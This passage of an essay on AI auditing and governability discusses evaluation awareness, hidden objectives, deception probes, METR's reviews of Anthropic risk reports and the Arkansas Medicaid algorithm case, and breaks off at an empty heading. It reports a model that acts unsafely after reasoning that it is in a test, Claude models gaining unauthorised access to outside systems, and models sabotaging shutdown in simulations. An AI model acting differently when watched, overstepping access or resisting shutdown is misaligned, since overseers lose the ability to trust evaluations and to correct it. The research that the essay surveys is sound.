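The sunset clause looks the most useful, provided revalidation means comparing scores with outcomes in use. Pluralism helps less than it seems, because a developer can train a model to do well on five public metrics, just as it can for one. An auditor can also slow the decay, which Gasser and colleagues treat as inevitable, by writing new questions for each audit and keeping them secret. A developer can still train for the general style of such questions, but not for the questions themselves.

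### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but language models can often recognise a test without anybody intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models distinguish transcripts of safety evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. It found that frontier models often can, but that the results are sensitive to the method. The choice of model used to produce the ordinary-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variance in the results, and changing it could reorder the ranking of models. A question that drew out one model's ability to spot tests could leave another close to guessing, so a low score for evaluation awareness may only mean that the researchers asked in the wrong way.

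A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulations, and examined their written reasoning in episodes with hazardous tasks. In 19% of single-exchange episodes, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test, compared with 6% of episodes where the model kept controlling the robot and saw the results of its actions. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It still acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion, compared with 39% of the others.

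Even if suspicion caused that whole difference, its effect on the overall result would be modest. If the model had been suspicious in a fifth of its episodes, for example, the test would have shown an unsafe rate of 36% when the rate without suspicion was 39%. But suspicion may not be the cause. The most obviously dangerous tasks may have both looked like tests and been easy to refuse. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and in one episode suspicion may even have made the model act less safely. The model reasoned that it was probably in an evaluation and that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", then poured the liquid.

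These figures also include only written suspicion. The GPT models in the study returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions. The summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning showed no suspicion, but summaries can omit things, so this is weak evidence that the model never suspected anything.

Models can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. During the evaluations, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. So an auditor can't assume that a model will be on its best behaviour when it believes it is being tested.

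Some effects of observation have little to do with safety. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between GPT-5.2 agents and varied what the agents were told about who was watching. When the prompt said that people were monitoring and evaluating the debate, the variety of the agents' vocabulary rose by about 25% from the first round to the last, compared with about 18% when the prompt described an audience that wasn't evaluating them. So the description of the observer can change a model's style, but the study didn't measure whether it changes how harmful the model is.

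*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. At a minimum, an auditor should say whether she measured the model's ability to sort transcripts, its stated suspicion during the test, or a change in its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour directly biases her results. It is also the hardest to measure, because she needs to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

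### What can be guaranteed against a strategic auditee

Suppose an auditor tests a bank's loan model by sending in applications, and the bank knows which ones are hers and can answer them however it likes. Whatever answers she gets, the bank could be using the same model for its customers or a different one. She cannot find out which by sending more applications, so without further assumptions, the audit guarantees nothing about how the bank treats its customers.

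The auditor can regain a guarantee by hiding her test. If the bank can't distinguish her applications from real ones, it has to treat both alike, and the ordinary formulas for sampling error apply again. The testers who posed as tenants in the classic studies of housing discrimination relied on this. Hiding a test from a language model is harder, because the model may detect that a request looks artificial.

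Another option is to make the bank commit to one model. It could deposit a digital fingerprint of the model before the audit, and then prove that the same model produced both the answers to the auditor and the decisions about customers. This stops the bank from swapping models, but a single model could still behave differently when it detects a test, as the Volkswagen software did.

An auditor can also detect false answers by checking them against records the bank doesn't know she has. Suppose the bank rejects 12% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 4% in another, but wants to report 4% for both. It must then give false answers for 8 of every 100 creditworthy applicants in the first group. If the auditor has decision letters from 36 randomly chosen creditworthy applicants in that group, and the bank doesn't know which 36, the chance that no letter contradicts the bank's answers is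 0.92³⁶, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer.

Finally, the auditor may know what kind of model the bank uses. If it is a points system that starts from a base score and adds or subtracts points for ten yes-or-no attributes, it has only 11 unknown numbers, and 11 well-chosen queries reveal the scores of all 1,024 possible applicants. A large neural network's earlier outputs place almost no limit on its next one, so a few queries reveal much less. Even with the points system, the auditor needs one of the other safeguards to know that the outputs came from the model in use.

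### Claims that behaviour may not settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can support claims about bias, robustness within stated bounds and the presence of a capability, but cannot show, however well auditors run them, that a model has no hidden objective or never deceives. A model that hides an objective during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had one.

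Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a company may be right that its model has no hidden objective even if its tests could not have found one.

Tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, which shows that it has the abilities those tasks require. But METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on what the model can do, and said it would need more hard ones. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several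 weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

The reliability of a claim that something never happened depends on how thoroughly people looked for it. When Anthropic first searched for unauthorised access to real systems, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

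This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but finding all four known incidents is only a small test of the method. A search with a 47% chance of finding each serious incident would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The search's designers also knew about those four incidents, so it may have been better at finding them than at finding unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

Seth and Sankarapu include bias among the claims that behavioural tests can settle, which is right for an ordinary loan model that cannot recognise an audit. But a bank that can recognise the auditor's applications could hide discrimination as completely as a model could hide an objective. Whether behavioural tests can settle a claim therefore depends on the auditee's ability to adapt to the audit as well as on the property being tested.

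They also compare the access that laws and other rules seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and call the difference the "audit gap". Their inventory has 21 entries, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB-53. Each of the seven they examine most closely has at least one claim for which the assumed access doesn't match what evaluators get. This comparison is open to dispute because they checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal text and had to infer how much access each one assumes. They accept that a company may satisfy the letter of a law with documents and its own statements. A company can therefore comply with some of these laws without anyone having verified its safety claims.

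### How far a clean record should move an auditor

The argument about hidden objectives can sound as if a clean record were worthless. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows when that is true:

odds of a flaw after a clean record = odds before × (chance that a flawed model passes / chance that a sound model passes)

The record is uninformative only if a flawed model would pass as often as a sound one. Suppose that the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model is flawed, and that a sound model would pass her tests 95% of the time:

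| Chance that a flawed model passes | Probability of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 10.5% |

In the last row, a clean record slightly raises the probability that the model is flawed, because a flawed model that recognises every test makes fewer mistakes on the tests than a sound model does. The effect is small here, but it means that a perfect score is not always more reassuring than a nearly perfect one.

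Some flaws are easier to detect by testing than others, however. Imagine 100 models, of which 90 are sound and always pass, eight have a flaw that shows up in 1% of tests, and two have a flaw that never shows up in tests. After 1,000 independent tests, all eight models with the detectable flaw will almost certainly have failed at least once. That leaves 92 models with clean records, two of them flawed, so the probability that a model with a clean record is flawed is about 2.2%, down from 10% before testing. It will stay at about 2.2% even if the auditor runs a million more tests of the same kind.

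Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that behaviour alone can't rule out a flaw that never shows up in testing. It can still rule out many other flaws, which may be enough when the stakes are modest. But 2.2% would be far too high for a flaw that could cause a catastrophe.

Nobody knows the real probabilities needed to interpret a clean test record. Tests on planted flaws give some idea of how often a flawed model passes, but natural flaws may be easier or harder to find. Evidence about a model's abilities also matters, since a model that is bad at concealment is unlikely to pass hundreds of varied tests while hiding an objective. Two auditors can agree about every test result and still disagree about the risk because they started with different estimates of how likely a flaw was.

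Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that regulators already accept this kind of evidence for aircraft and medical devices. They reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products operate in. Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how often a flawed product would pass its tests, and AI auditors mostly lack the good grounds that aircraft engineers have for making that estimate.

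### Evidence from inside the model

To get below 2.2%, the auditor needs evidence that differs between a sound model and an unsound one that behaves perfectly under test. The model's internal activity may provide it, and the simplest tool for examining that activity is a linear probe. Researchers record the activity, a long list of numbers, while the model produces responses they know to be honest or deceptive. They then find a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two kinds of response, and use it to score new ones.

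Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones.

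A probe that worked equally well on whole models could make it much less likely that a model that passes has a flaw. If it caught 95% of models whose flaw never shows up under test, it would clear an average of 0.1 of the two such models, along with about 89 sound ones. The probability that a cleared model had a flaw would be about 0.1%, down from 2.2% without the probe. If the probe caught only half of such models, the probability would be about 1.1%.

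Probes are probably less useful in audits than the published figures suggest. Researchers build a probe from constructed examples of deception, and a real hidden objective might produce different internal activity. The objective may also be inactive during the test, so there may be no deception to detect. As with an automated judge, most flags are false when failures are rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 9% of the flags from a probe with the published error rates will be correct.

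Other evidence about internal tools is mixed. In the AuditBench experiments on planted flaws, tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only queried it. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say research on models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap.

They therefore propose a voluntary pilot that combines a probe with two other kinds of evidence. The first is activation patching, in which researchers change parts of the model's internal activity to test whether those parts cause its behaviour. The second is a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether that training produced the pattern the probe relies on. An outside verifier would repeat all three analyses on secure hardware, without being able to copy the model, and publish the outcome even if the analyses failed. Someone other than the company would set the minimum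 standards in advance, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95.

Agreement between three methods is harder to fake than a good result from one, although a developer could still train a model to pass all three. Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They describe full patching of models with more than 405 billion weights as aspirational.

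A more basic problem is that the pilot would test only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which the verifier must be able to check on a set of examples. One such claim is that the model refuses to help make biological weapons. Testing it would give better evidence about why a model refuses, but the claim that a model has no hidden objective does not have this form. The pilot would have to go further to test the claims that the paper began with.

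### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an absence claim of this kind. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and its alignment assessment. Its listed limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, the report rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition.

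In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

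These positions are consistent. If Anthropic's methods might miss a dangerous model, a clean result should only slightly lower the odds that a model is dangerous. The risk can still be low even if nobody has ruled out misalignment, because a model with limited abilities may be unable to cause a catastrophe whatever its aims. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, which a reader who saw only that METR agreed with the rating would not know.

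The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, assessing its argument without testing the models. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions. METR says Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but altered none of the conclusions.

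METR had raised similar concerns in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment.

A second review that spring dealt with the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. That evidence included a survey about the model's use, which METR criticised for its small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

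By November METR had much more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Giving the auditor more access did not let the public see more. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra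 argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Readers of the November assessment can see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what most of that evidence shows.

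## What it takes to show that a system is governable

A regulator can learn very little from even a good test record about whether people would notice if the system went wrong and could put things right.

The US Department of Defense made "governable" one of its AI principles in 2020. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, quote its central requirement, the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An off switch is an obvious requirement for a drone, but it helps less when a computer has wrongly cut a woman's benefits, because she needs a different decision in her own case.

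Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, define governability more broadly. They studied the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and call a system governable to the degree that an organisation can know, interpret, act on and correct it. They define the system as the "system-in-use", which includes the people who rely on the model, their paperwork and their supervisors. How governable a system is also depends on where the organisation draws its boundary. If a benefits office can reverse any single decision but only its software vendor can repair the code, the office can govern individual cases but not the fault behind them.

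Other accounts focus on whether institutions can find out how a decision was made, challenge the reasoning and check it afterwards. This is an important addition because an organisation could understand and correct its own system without ever letting an outsider question it.

Together, the definitions include six components for an auditor to look for: traceability, explanation, contestability, intervention (stopping or limiting the system), correction, and the authority to do any of these.

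### Two offices with the same error rate

Imagine two benefits offices that use the same model to set people's hours of home care. On 1 January each office makes 10,000 decisions, and the model wrongly cuts the hours of 200 people at each office. An auditor would measure an error rate of 2% at both.

The first office logs every decision, gives people reasons, hears appeals, and has a manager who can suspend the model. In February several people with the same diagnosis win their appeals. Staff compare the logs and find a coding fault that caused 150 of the 200 errors. The manager suspends the model for that diagnosis, and by the end of March the office has restored care to all 150 people. The second office has no logs, no appeals and no such manager, so all 200 people wait for their next annual assessment.

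The second office's clients spend a total of 2,400 months with too little care (200 people for 12 months each). The first office's clients spend 1,050 months (150 people for three months each and 50 for 12), even if nobody else there wins an appeal.

An auditor could detect this difference by measuring how long errors last as well as how often they occur, but only after errors have occurred. If the model had made no errors this year, the two offices would have had identical results, even though the second would still have no way to notice if an update raised the error rate to 10% next year.

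Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model with the same 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the model through a randomised rollout, so it can compare the results with earlier practice. It also logs when doctors override the model and monitors it for drift. The other let doctors use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only the first hospital can defend with high confidence its decision to use the model.

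They call the missing quality "evaluability", a system's capability to generate, maintain and renew enough evidence for such decisions. Their rule is:

take decision D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here Conf(D | E) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the evidence E justifies decision D. The threshold τ(D) is higher when a mistake would do more harm, and the organisation must set it in advance. The evidence should have six properties: observability, attributability, intervenability, verifiability, calibration and temporal validity (the evidence is still current). The same rule applies when deciding whether a system is safe enough to run and whether it is worth paying for.

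The formula is less exact than it looks, because Srivastava and Sah deliberately leave open how to calculate the confidence. An auditor would have to choose a method before she could compute anything. In the hospital example, a randomised rollout might show the first hospital that the model is useless, in which case the better evidence would justify withdrawing it. A hospital can also know what it ought to do but be unable to do it, for instance if only the vendor can pause the model.

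### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person received. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and almost half of recipients had their services reduced, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the challenge, puts the number at about 4,000 of 8,000 people. Those with conditions such as cerebral palsy faced cuts of 20% to 50%.

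In principle, the algorithm should have been easier to govern than the nurses, whose judgement is much harder to reconstruct. It was a kind of flowchart that used about 60 questionnaire answers and fitted on some 20 printed pages. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains in *Court Ordered Information* that federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. But according to the lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nurses blamed the computer when people asked why they had lost hours.

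During a federal trial in 2016, De Liban asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to classify one of the plaintiffs from her assessment. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore her hours. The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Fries later disputed that the diabetes omission was an error, but the vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was.

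The federal court ordered the agency to explain its decisions better. The agency changed its notices and went on using the algorithm.

A separate case in state court stopped it. Seven people sued over the way the agency had adopted the rule, alleging that they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In February 2017 the judge barred the agency from using the algorithm to cut those seven people's care. The judge extended the ban to the whole state on 14 May 2018, about 28 months after the launch. The statewide ban was imposed because the agency had not properly told the public what it was changing when it adopted the rule, so nobody had to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate.

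Even then, the state had nothing to replace the algorithm with. Federal officials had approved no other method and ruled out a return to nurses' discretion, according to an email quoted by Arkansas Online. The agency issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm. The judge blocked the rule and held the agency in contempt. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), available on Justia, the state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of the earlier order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the agency "appears to have circumvented" the order, Arkansas Online reported.

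In January 2019 the state moved to a new system, which classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to De Liban's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. This time the appeals process failed. People who appeal in time have a right to keep their care until the hearing, but the agency cut the care of three people who had done so, and they went without needed help for two to three months. The agency called the cuts a mistake. Legal Aid of Arkansas, in *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023), says it had warned the agency about the problem at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019.

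The Eighth Circuit decided only that the three plaintiffs' allegations were enough for their case to proceed, so its ruling doesn't establish which officials were at fault. The case ended in 2023 with a $460,000 settlement that also required the agency to change its appeal procedures and notices, train its staff and report regularly to Legal Aid.

Nebraska faces a similar dispute. In May 2026, a man with developmental disabilities sued the state over an assessment system that his lawyers say uses an algorithm to cut home care (Legal Aid of Nebraska, *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, 2026).

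### What an auditor would collect

To test traceability, an auditor can draw past decisions at random and ask staff to reconstruct what information went in, which version of the model processed it, what came out and who approved it. If staff can reconstruct every decision in a sample of 60, the auditor can be fairly confident that they could reconstruct at least 95% of all decisions. The test is misleading if staff only run each case through the same software again, because faulty software will repeat its errors and appear to pass. The error in Arkansas came out when someone who understood the rules reviewed the case independently. A language model may also give a different answer on a second run, so the office needs to have kept the original output and settings.

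The federal order in Arkansas supplies usable criteria for explanations. As the Eighth Circuit describes it, notices had to be in plain terms, explain why the agency was reducing benefits, refer to the method where applicable, and be as specific as practicable about the person's health. In an Illinois case that the court cites, a notice allegedly said only that the cut was "based on the individual assessment and the medical documents provided", which gives the reader no specific fact to dispute. An auditor could show real notices to people in the programme and ask which fact they would challenge. A clear explanation can still be false, so she should then change that fact in a copy of the system and see whether the decision changes. False explanations are a particular risk with language models, which generate an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not match the computation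 that produced the decision.

The usual measure of contestability is the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed. A low rate does not show that most of the disputed decisions were right. De Liban says that at one point in the Arkansas dispute, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won. Yet the software was miscalculating the hours of hundreds of people, who had no way to discover the errors.

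A high reversal rate can also be misleading. If 20 of 200 wrongly treated people appeal and 18 of them win, the reversal rate is 90%, but the appeals corrected only 9% of the errors. To learn this, the auditor needs an independent review of a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. She should also check whether people keep their benefits during the appeal and whether they can win without a lawyer. Arkansas restored the three plaintiffs' care only after they sued or their lawyer contacted the agency. In another Medicaid case, *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee wrote that disadvantaged people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get the benefits the law gives them.

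An institution can also have an appeals procedure and still work against the people who use it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. It identifies six kinds of response, including denying responsibility, making concessions to buy time, and restricting people's ability to object. Because it covers cases chosen for being well documented and high-impact, it doesn't show how common each response is. It advises challengers to rely more on procedural rights, which were used to stop the Arkansas algorithm, than on technical arguments. It also advises keeping up the pressure after winning, since putting a victory into practice is a separate stage.

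Intervention is easier to measure. The auditor can order an unannounced shutdown and time how long the system takes to stop issuing decisions. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose similar measures for robots, such as the time between a robot's call for help and a person's intervention. But noticing a problem and agreeing on a response often take longer than the shutdown itself. If a bad update causes four wrong decisions a day and the office takes 60 days to notice and agree on what to do, it will have made 240 wrong decisions before anybody uses a switch that works in five minutes. So the drill should begin with a planted sign of trouble, such as a cluster of odd appeals, and continue until a replacement is running.

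Pistillo and Stix add that the system may not cooperate, since some AI models have tried to sabotage their own shutdown in controlled simulations. They therefore want testers to attack the control measures as well as test how the model behaves. A routine drill with a well-behaved model is weak evidence about what would happen with one that resists, and a model that hides its aims might also behave well during the drill.

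Correction means repairing both the system and the harm it has done. To test whether the system can be repaired, the auditor can ask for a rollback drill, in which staff restore an earlier version and run cases with known answers. A rollback that works in a test environment can still fail in practice if the old version can't read current data, and it can also bring back an old fault. To test whether the harm can be repaired, she can pick a known error, ask the agency to find everyone it affected, and measure how many of them got back what they had lost and how long it took. Counting resolved complaints is not enough, because an agency can settle every complaint it receives and leave the same error in place for everyone who didn't complain. Similarly, the first state court order in Arkansas protected only the seven people who had sued.

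Authority is the hardest component to test, because it may exist only on an organisation chart. The auditor should look for a named person who can suspend the system without asking anyone else, and for evidence of how that person has used the power. Five years without a suspension could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to act. The auditor can learn more by tracing each past warning to the person who could have acted on it. In Arkansas, this would have uncovered 18 warnings about the same unfixed problem.

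Simons and Broniatowski used a simulation to study where such warnings get stuck. They had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender and apply the NIST framework to problems such as an unexplained disparity between groups of borrowers. A language model then scored the 120 responses. All 120 got full marks for understanding the role and for identifying who was responsible for what. The responses differed much more in whether they got the problem to someone who could act on it and brought a decision back to the staff who had to carry it out:

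| Simulated role | Responses with a strong connection to authority |
|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 19 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski don't claim that real employees would behave this way. The prompts assigned the roles, so it isn't surprising that characters with more power found it easier to use that power. But the result suggests that an auditor should look at the people closest to a system, who may be the first to see a fault and the least able to act on it.

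The results also depended on the type of system. The scoring model rated 17 of 60 responses as plausibly reducing risk when the lender used an ordinary risk-scoring model, compared with five of 60 when underwriters used a language model as an assistant. When the problem was that underwriters had come to rely too much on the assistant, none of the 20 responses met that standard. Staff can adjust an ordinary model's scores and thresholds, but it is less clear what to change when the problem is people's habits.

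### Attempts to score governability

All of this takes a lot of work inside the auditee's offices. The Symmetrian Index is an attempt at a score that an auditor could calculate from outside. Human annotators rate a model's responses for transparency, reversibility, comprehensibility, plurality and proportionality. On about 100 responses each, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored at or near 5 out of 5 for comprehensibility, but only about 2.4 for reversibility. Claude scored 0.04 out of 1 for revealing how it had reached its answer and 0.02 for offering anything an auditor could use to check that answer.

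The index rests on a sound distinction, because people can fully understand an answer without being able to verify it. The numbers are preliminary. One person did most of the scoring, so it is unclear how much the pattern reflects that person's reading of the criteria, and two models are too few to show that the pattern holds for language models in general.

A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that the model's text cannot show whether an office keeps logs or whether its manager has the power to suspend the model. The two benefits offices use the same model, which would write the same kind of text in both, so both offices would get the same score. A developer could also raise the score by training the model to end each answer with a case number, whether or not that number had a record. Text is good evidence only on narrower points, such as whether a chatbot tells people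 about their right to appeal and gives them the correct deadline.

Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, looks at the model's internal activity instead. Ruddell defines governability as the degree to which people can detect a model's errors before it commits to an answer, and correct them once detected. This gives four combinations:

| | Correction works | Correction doesn't work |
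|---|---|---|
| Warning before the error | Governable | Monitor only |
| No warning | Steer blind | Ungovernable |

Of the three instruction-following models that Ruddell could assess for warning signals, two showed none before they went wrong. The third, Phi-3-mini, showed one 57 tokens (words or parts of words) in advance. The detection rate fell from 100% to 34% when the model's word choice included some randomness, as it often does in deployment. Benchmark accuracy didn't predict which models showed a signal, further evidence that performance and governability are separate.

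Three small models can't show how common such failures are, and Ruddell supplies the detection formulas only on request, which makes the results hard to check. The label "ungovernable" applies only to control while the model is running. Medicaid rules require a state to give at least ten days' notice before it cuts someone's benefits. If people can use those ten days to find and reverse a mistake, the office can correct mistakes even from a model that gives no warning. Ruddell's own advice for the worst category includes external verification, which also depends on the organisation around the model.

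*EmbodiedGovBench* comes closer to what an auditor needs because it is designed to test robot systems while they run. Testers withdraw a permission, degrade a sensor or install a new software version, then record whether the robot stays within its limits, recovers safely, accepts a human override and leaves a complete record. Qin and colleagues measure seven dimensions because a robot can complete its task even when control over it has failed. For example, an ordinary benchmark would pass a robot that delivered a parcel by opening a door it had no permission to open.

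The researchers disclose that the benchmark is part of a programme in which they also design software for controlling robots, so tests by others would be valuable. The benchmark also covers mainly the technical side of governability. A robot that accepts an override within a second is still out of control if the supervisor is absent or needs a director's signature before pressing the button. An auditor can't detect these problems by benchmarking the robot, so she would have to run an override drill with the people who work there.

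### Does measurement drive governance?

The case for concentrating on behavioural measurement is still strong, because regulators can't enforce a limit on something they can't measure. The chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives in place, made American fuel-economy standards practical by letting regulators repeat the same test on every model. Emissions trading depended on continuous measurement of what industrial plants released. Once satellites could trace methane leaks to particular operators, companies began repairing major leaks within days of detection.

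The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to run standardised, state-of-the-art evaluations, but without reproducible tests, the developers largely decide how to measure themselves. Reliable public scores for sycophancy or deception could make companies compete to improve them, much as official ratings turned fuel economy into a selling point for cars. Few organisations will commission an evaluation that takes months of expert work, so cheaper tools could make evaluations routine. Secure ways of analysing a model without copying it would weaken companies' main argument for refusing access. If the main obstacle is a lack of tools, an engineer may achieve more by building them than by moving into policy.

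Critics can accept all of this and still object that showing a system is governable requires separate evidence. A better behavioural benchmark would still give the two benefits offices the same score, only more precisely. The historical examples depended on institutions. A satellite image leads to a repair because it identifies an operator that regulators, customers or investors can pressure. New York's impact ratios were also public, but the law let employers carry on whatever the ratios showed.

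Both sides want more measurement, and reversal rates and timed drills are measurements too. Secure access and cheaper review of a system's records would help an auditor test both governability and behaviour. The two sides disagree about what is missing, which probably varies from case to case. For a new frontier model, the missing piece may well be a reliable test of whether the model deceives people. In Arkansas, anyone who understood the rules could have checked a sample of cases by hand, but nobody with the power to correct the software did so until a lawyer asked in court.

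Sometimes governance also has to come before measurement. In June 2018 the Arkansas court ordered the state's Department of Human Services to publish how many people its nurses had assessed each month before it began using the algorithm, and how many people it had failed or refused to reassess since February 2017. The department published the figures on its website and states there that it did so because of the order.

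## How a finding leads to consequences

Suppose the bank's auditor has reported wrongful rejection rates of 12% and 4% for the two groups. Whether later applicants get fairer decisions depends on who receives the report, whether the bank has to respond, what anyone can order the bank to do, and who checks the bank's fix.

### From report to repair

The most detailed timetable for these steps is in a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, but a banking regulator could use the same procedure. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the company could not keep a bad one to itself.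 Several deadlines follow:

- Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended correction.
- Within seven more days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

Two weeks is a short time to repair a model, so the verifier would often be judging a plan rather than a finished repair. The department could order another assessment to check whether the company had carried out the plan, but it wouldn't have to. The bill also leaves open when a company must accept a correction it disagrees with, and tells the department to write rules on that. The bill gives clear powers only for emergencies. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours, and the Secretary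 of Commerce may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a simpler approach, often called "comply or explain". A platform that receives an audit opinion other than "positive" has one month to adopt a report on how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons. This at least gives regulators a record they can question.

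Whoever checks the repair needs new data. Suppose the bank retrains its model and gets wrongful rejection rates of 5% and 4% for the two groups on the applications the auditor used. The bank has seen those applications, so it may have tuned the model to them specifically. A check on 100 new creditworthy applicants from each group would still leave the gap uncertain. If it found the same one-point gap, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −5 to 7 percentage points, compared with about −0.3 to 2.3 for 2,000 applicants from each group. It also helps if someone other than the original auditor checks the repair, at least when the bank followed her advice, because she has a reason to find that the advice worked.

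### Evidence that audits change systems

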